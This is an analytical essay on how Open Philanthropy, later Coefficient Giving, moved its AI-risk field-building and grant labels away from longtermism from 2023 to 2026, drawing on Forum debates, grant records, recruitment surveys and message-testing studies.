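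Ryan Greenblatt got a much larger answer by counting what people alive today could gain. He thought that if AI went well, it might make their lives more than 1,000 times better, for instance through immortality or greatly increased intelligence. On that assumption, living to see that future matters far more than any ordinary improvement in health. In a footnote he conceded that a narrower concern with experiences like our present ones might favour speeding up AI over making it safer. His argument is therefore open to MacAskill's earlier worry that people who think only of their own generation could want AI sooner.

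Two years later, in the comments on another Forum post, Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, wrote that concern for future people was a crux after all. By the more optimistic of their calculations, reducing existential risk would save a present life for about $9,000, while spending the same money on preventing malaria would save about two. Another commenter called this "clearly wrong". In that commenter's example, a safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, cuts the risk by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, at $325 each.

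Nearly all of the gap comes from different assumptions about what it costs to reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley's best guess implies that each percentage point of risk reduction costs about 30 times as much under their $400 billion package as in the reply. Thornley admitted that any such estimate has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence on how much a given project reduces the risk. Until someone can estimate that better, a donor who cares only about present people could reasonably take either side.

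### Losing the underlying reasoning

If the case for working on catastrophic risks depends on longtermism, and longtermism turns out to be false, an impartial person should move to another cause. Barnes worried that people who had entered the field without learning to compare causes would stay in it.

Commenters had debated this in June. Replying to Zabel, OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and just told people that some charities are extremely effective, the movement might have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority. Nanda had raised a similar worry about his own proposal. OllieBase admitted that the movement's priorities had not changed much recently, which weakened the comparison. OllieBase also noted that people who depend on effective altruist funders have a reason not to disagree with them in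 public, so the Forum threads may understate how much opposition there was.

Jelle Donders argued that people trained to look for the most useful work will take existential risk seriously for as long as it deserves priority, while people recruited only to reduce existential risk may never look for anything else, and a community of them could become dogmatic. Nick Laing expected that many people would agree with a warning of death alone, but few would devote their lives to the problem. He pointed to religions and the civil rights movement as examples of lasting movements with deep philosophical foundations. He suggested that someone test this by starting a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists and seeing whether it lasted.

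Other commenters thought the field had less need for philosophers. David Nash wrote that more people, especially senior professionals, were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a general idea, and that only a small group needed to work on comparing risks. Kosoy was willing to recruit people who simply found the mathematics interesting. A vaccine specialist can do useful work without reconsidering whether pandemics are the world's most important problem, so Donders's argument applies most directly to the people who decide how much money should go to pandemics. Donders and Laing still supported trying other approaches, as Zabel had proposed.

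### Longtermism and a funder's ranking of causes

In the autumn of 2025, the Forum had just held an essay contest with the editors of an academic collection on longtermism when a user called cb posted *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. She argued that people can support work on existential and other catastrophic risks without accepting longtermism. She thought efforts to improve the far future beyond survival probably do need the philosophy, but they also need evidence that their effects would be predictable and lasting. She wanted writers to discuss particular projects instead of the general theory.

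One reader replied that writing about longtermism had a strong record. The reader thought Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and biosecurity was hard to explain without it, and that longtermists still made up most of the people who thought clearly about how strange the future might become. In response, cb agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that it had also driven away capable, less philosophical people.

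She conceded more on funding. Max Nadeau had pointed out to her that longtermism isn't necessary for supporting work on catastrophic risks, but that it clearly affects how a funder such as Open Philanthropy weighs existential risks against lesser catastrophes. She agreed, and wrote that she should have made it clearer that "not necessary" does not mean "not relevant". Two grantmakers could work under the name "Global Catastrophic Risks" and agree on every probability, including that recovery from a lesser disaster is almost certain. The one who counted future generations might still pay for refuges meant to keep a few thousand people alive, while the other might spend the same money on hospitals.

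## Field-building messages and funding from 2024 to 2026

The field-building team changed its name before it changed its appeal to newcomers. In May 2024, at least seven months after the renaming, Open Philanthropy was still using a 2021 call for outreach projects. Staff then replaced it with two others and had published at least one of them by September.

### The old call and its replacements

In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, Bergal and Zabel (2021) wanted to grow "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". Asya Bergal worked on Zabel's team. They thought "effective altruism, longtermism, and related ideas" could realistically become "routine parts of conversation" among intellectuals. They asked for programmes for promising people aged 15 to 25, and for podcasts, books and other media to spread the ideas widely. They suggested,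 for example, a free two-week summer school in Oxford for gifted high-school students, with "a more explicitly longtermist focus" than existing camps. In a footnote, they said they wanted more people for longtermist work and had not thought through how valuable the projects looked from other perspectives. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had received 93 applications and given out more than $5 million.

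The first replacement, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, opens with a forecast by staff that transformative AI might arrive in the coming decades. They did not know whether the change would go well, but believed that people could improve the odds now. They wanted to help new people into "work focused on addressing risks from transformative AI", support those already there and add to public discussion. They did not mention longtermism, and an applicant could accept their whole case while caring only about people alive today.

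They also had audiences other than gifted students in mind, and their hypothetical projects included a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a weekly London meetup for mid-career professionals. Judging by David Nash's comment on what interests senior professionals, a call about AI suits them better than the 2021 call did.

In the other replacement call, Open Philanthropy sought programmes and events on "effective altruism, global catastrophic risks, biosecurity, AI for epistemics, forecasting, and other areas". AI for epistemics means using AI to help people reason and form accurate beliefs. Staff gave examples of past grants, including Effective Altruism Global, a conference series, and Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk. Zabel had wanted recruiters to put less emphasis on both effective altruism and longtermism. Her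 colleagues dropped longtermism from both calls but kept effective altruism as one of several topics in the broader one.

The range of fundable projects changed less than the wording. Bergal and Zabel's examples in 2021 already included a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, an online AI safety course and a careers talk on defending against biological catastrophes. After 2024, anyone whose project fitted only the old call could still use the team's general application form, and staff told applicants that their choice between the two new calls was unlikely to affect the outcome. Someone could have proposed the same AI workshop in 2021 and 2024, but the stated reason for funding it would have changed from the long-term future to the dangers of the coming decades. It is harder to tell whether staff would have scored it differently, because the 2021 footnote gave a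 standard for judging projects and the new calls gave none.

### Effective altruism grants under the new label

Open Philanthropy continued to fund effective altruism community building and filed the grants under global catastrophic risks. One example is the $687,589 grant for the Global Challenges Project, whose description staff had rewritten. According to Open Philanthropy, the money supported a summer programme for leaders of effective altruism groups and a scheme that paired newer community members with experienced ones.

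Much larger sums went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds and supports the movement. In November 2023, the month of Barnes's post, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the Centre through its legal parents. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023) records $3,342,240 for the British entity, and Good Ventures lists $3,513,240 for the American one, for a total of about $6.9 million. Both came under the aim of "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

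Another grant, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, followed in May 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) lists it as $8,951,781, a figure staff updated that October. By April 2025 they had raised it to $23,153,562, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024). It is unclear how many years the larger sum covers, so the Centre's yearly support may not have risen. But Open Philanthropy probably would not have added about $14 million to this grant if it were using its new label to back away from effective altruism.

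Open Philanthropy also used the label "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" for work whose description showed no connection to effective altruism. *FAR AI* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy staff recommended $1.8 million over two years in April 2024 for events, outreach and other programmes run by FAR AI, an AI safety organisation. Readers could not tell from the label alone whether a grant would pay for effective altruism conferences or AI workshops.

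### Two more changes of name in 2025

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says the main reason was to correct a misunderstanding. Because most of the organisation's AI grants aimed to reduce risks, some people had concluded that its staff opposed AI or technological progress in general, but the staff described themselves as "strongly pro-technology". The organisation's image was therefore a stated motive for this change, whereas in 2023 Zabel had denied that publicity was her main reason for preferring "GCR".

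Staff also wanted a name that covered grants to help people gain the largest benefits from AI. They considered describing this work as "mitigating the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but thought a clearer name would serve readers better. For AI at least, the new name covers the efforts to improve the quality of the future that Barnes thought the 2023 label left out. Staff called this work a "nascent area", and the vast majority of the work they funded still aimed to prevent catastrophes.

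They wrote, "Our core priorities remain unchanged." They were not leaving any area or changing how they evaluated grants, but they expected to widen the scope of their AI funding over time.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the new name to the organisation's work with more donors. For most of its history it had served mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders still treated the two as the same thing. In a post for Forum readers, Coefficient Giving added that the old name had led some journalists to think it was part of OpenAI and some potential grantees to mistake it for the Open Society Foundations. None of these reasons concerned longtermism.

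But the November change did affect how field-building fitted into the organisation. Programmes became funds that outside donors could join, and staff divided the work of the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme between two funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund took the AI work. The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund took effective altruism projects concerned with these risks, along with research and field-building that covered several risks. The team kept its members, structure and projects. Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with effective altruism would change.

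The second fund still supports "projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement", according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. Eli Rose, the only person listed on its team, kept the title of programme director for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Both calls for proposals also continued after the change. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* still names the movement in its title, and the opening of the AI call is unchanged.

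The split could matter more as other donors arrive, because a donor worried about AI can now join the AI fund without also joining the one that supports effective altruism groups. Staff accepted that when partners choose among funds, the money may not go exactly where staff would have sent it. This need not reduce support for effective altruism, since Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its own giving. But the balance between the two funds no longer depends only on Coefficient Giving's judgement.

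### How people came into the field

Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, described a team that had grown to 11 staff, who made up a third of the people making AI grants at Coefficient Giving. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its remit was still global catastrophic risks, but it now worked mostly on AI. The grantees she named included MATS, which trains AI safety researchers; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; the Centre for Effective Altruism; and 80,000 Hours. She did not say how much of the $150 million went to AI programmes and how much to effective altruism ones.

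Her evidence that such work changes careers came largely from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023. She and Zabel seem to have drawn on the first for the 2021 call. It covered about 200 people whom advisers had selected for their potential "to do good longtermist work". They had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and thought 16 would have been better. Asked what had most increased their expected impact, they named effective altruism groups more often than anything else. In 2026, Bergal described the people in both surveys as doing, or likely to do, "impactful GCR work", applying the new term retroactively, as had happened with the old grants.

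The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of policy and technical organisations, and promising early-career people. They named the four influences that had mattered most to their career paths, without a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|
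| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and its regional conferences | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Writing by Nick Bostrom, by Peter Singer or by Toby Ord | 4% each |
| MATS | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 2% |

Bergal warned that the team had found respondents ad hoc, some through the organisations it was assessing. Respondents may also have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before the renaming and the boom in public interest in AI. The low figures for MATS and the online course are therefore weak evidence of how many people such programmes bring in now.

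The surveys cannot show whether Zabel is right to worry that effective altruism puts off some capable recruits, because they covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. Suppose 100 able students visit an effective altruism group. Ten go on to work on AI safety, and another 30 would have done so if the philosophy had not put them off. A survey of people in the field would include the ten, who would credit the group, and miss the 30. Its results would be the same if those 30 had never been open to the work. To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow students who left, or compare what similar students go on to do after joining different kinds of group.

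Bergal's impressions since then are more favourable to Zabel's argument. Bergal thought that before 2023 many more people doing valuable AI safety work had come through effective altruism, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. This weakens the counterargument Zabel had found strongest, that few full-time workers had arrived without the movement. But Bergal offered no newer figures, and AI had become far more prominent in the meantime, so people may be arriving directly because of the news rather than because of what recruiters say.

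She also asked several people how they had come to their work, and admitted she had picked the stories partly to suit her case. Nanda had argued in 2022 for a shortcut past moral philosophy, but had taken the longer route himself. He spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, and a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop being such a perfectionist about AI safety careers. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came through a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society. He already thought superintelligence would be frightening, but had not expected it in his lifetime. He thought he probably needed to be around clever people who planned careers in the field before he would seriously consider one. Although one group was for effective altruism and the other for AI safety, both men gave much of the credit to the people they met there.

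### How the public reacts to the names

David Moss had found research lacking in 2023, and his own team at Rethink Priorities went on to produce it. The team had already tested messages for particular organisations, mostly in private, and MacAskill had quoted some of the results. It sought money for a broader study on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public. The proposal, Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, describes the debate over names as largely "a priori speculation". In April 2024, at least six months after adopting one of the names to be tested, Open Philanthropy filled the remaining funding gap with $88,240, the amount given in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities*. It filed the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

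In the resulting pilot studies, Rethink Priorities compared "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risk reduction". For one study, researchers randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group rated the terms alone, one rated descriptions without the terms, and one rated both together, all on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. Longtermism received the lowest ratings in all three groups. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the better-liked terms, just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving".

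In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of 4, so people liked it less but were not hostile to it. Moss put the chance that a randomly chosen person would rate AI safety above longtermism at about 78 percent, and the chance that they would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction at 51 percent. Respondents also most wanted to learn more about AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction, and least about longtermism.

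These results favour the name Open Philanthropy had chosen, but they do not separate reactions to the word "longtermism" from reactions to the idea. The description of catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, while longtermism was described as influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Moss suggested that people may have preferred the concrete threats, or disliked a term that sounded like an ideology. A longtermist argument that began with pandemics might do better. Longtermism had also done about as well as existential risk in earlier tests that MacAskill quoted, so the ranking may depend on the wording and the audience.

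A third pilot is relevant to Zabel's advice to tell people that they and their loved ones might die. About 1,400 American adults saw either a mild or a more provocative description of each of several causes. The mild version for AI described making it safe through research and regulation, while the provocative one mentioned human extinction. Respondents generally liked the provocative versions less, though how much less varied widely by cause. They liked the two versions for pandemic preparedness about equally, even though the provocative one mentioned the destruction of humanity. The researchers thought COVID-19 might have made such language seem less alarmist.

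Average ratings can mislead recruiters, because a message that most people find dull and a few find compelling may bring in more full-time workers than one that everybody mildly likes. Nick Laing had made a related point about warnings of death. Field-builders recruit mostly among the young, and younger respondents liked longtermism somewhat more than older ones did. It still did poorly with them, however, and the samples were small at the extremes of age. Moss also explained that each person had rated several items side by side. Researchers would need to show each person only one message to learn how many people would respond to it in ordinary life.

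Intuition does not seem a good substitute for such tests. Before releasing the results, the team let users of the prediction site Manifold bet on six of them. The bettors got four wrong, and gave a 67 percent chance that the British would prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction.

Rethink Priorities ran further tests for the Centre for Effective Altruism's website. In October 2025, *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reported that taglines with the phrase "doing good better" won less support and interest than others, including ones about doing "the most good". These tests compared different ways of presenting effective altruism. Moss then wrote on Manifund that the next studies would probably compare AI messages with general effective altruism ones, which is the choice recruiters face. None of the experiments he had reported by then measured whether anyone joined a course, changed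 their degree or took a job.

### The search for founders

By 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for people who could start organisations. Its staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that they had funded dozens of AI safety projects in ten years, but that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project devoted to them. They attributed this to a shortage of promising applications. For example, nobody suitable was applying to advise governments in important but neglected countries, improve model specifications (documents that set out how an AI model should behave) or build security software for AI developers.

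Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives, begins, "The world is not ready for transformative AI." It then says there are critical problems "that no one owns" and that readers could solve one. In September 2026, the opening page mentioned neither longtermism nor effective altruism. It appealed to readers' ambition and did not include the warning about their own deaths that Zabel had proposed.

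Bergal wanted some of these founders to work on field-building itself. She thought many of the people AI safety organisations were then hiring, including at the evaluation group METR and on Anthropic's safety teams, could start or help start organisations that bring others into the field. She expected them to have more impact that way than in the research and policy jobs they were taking.
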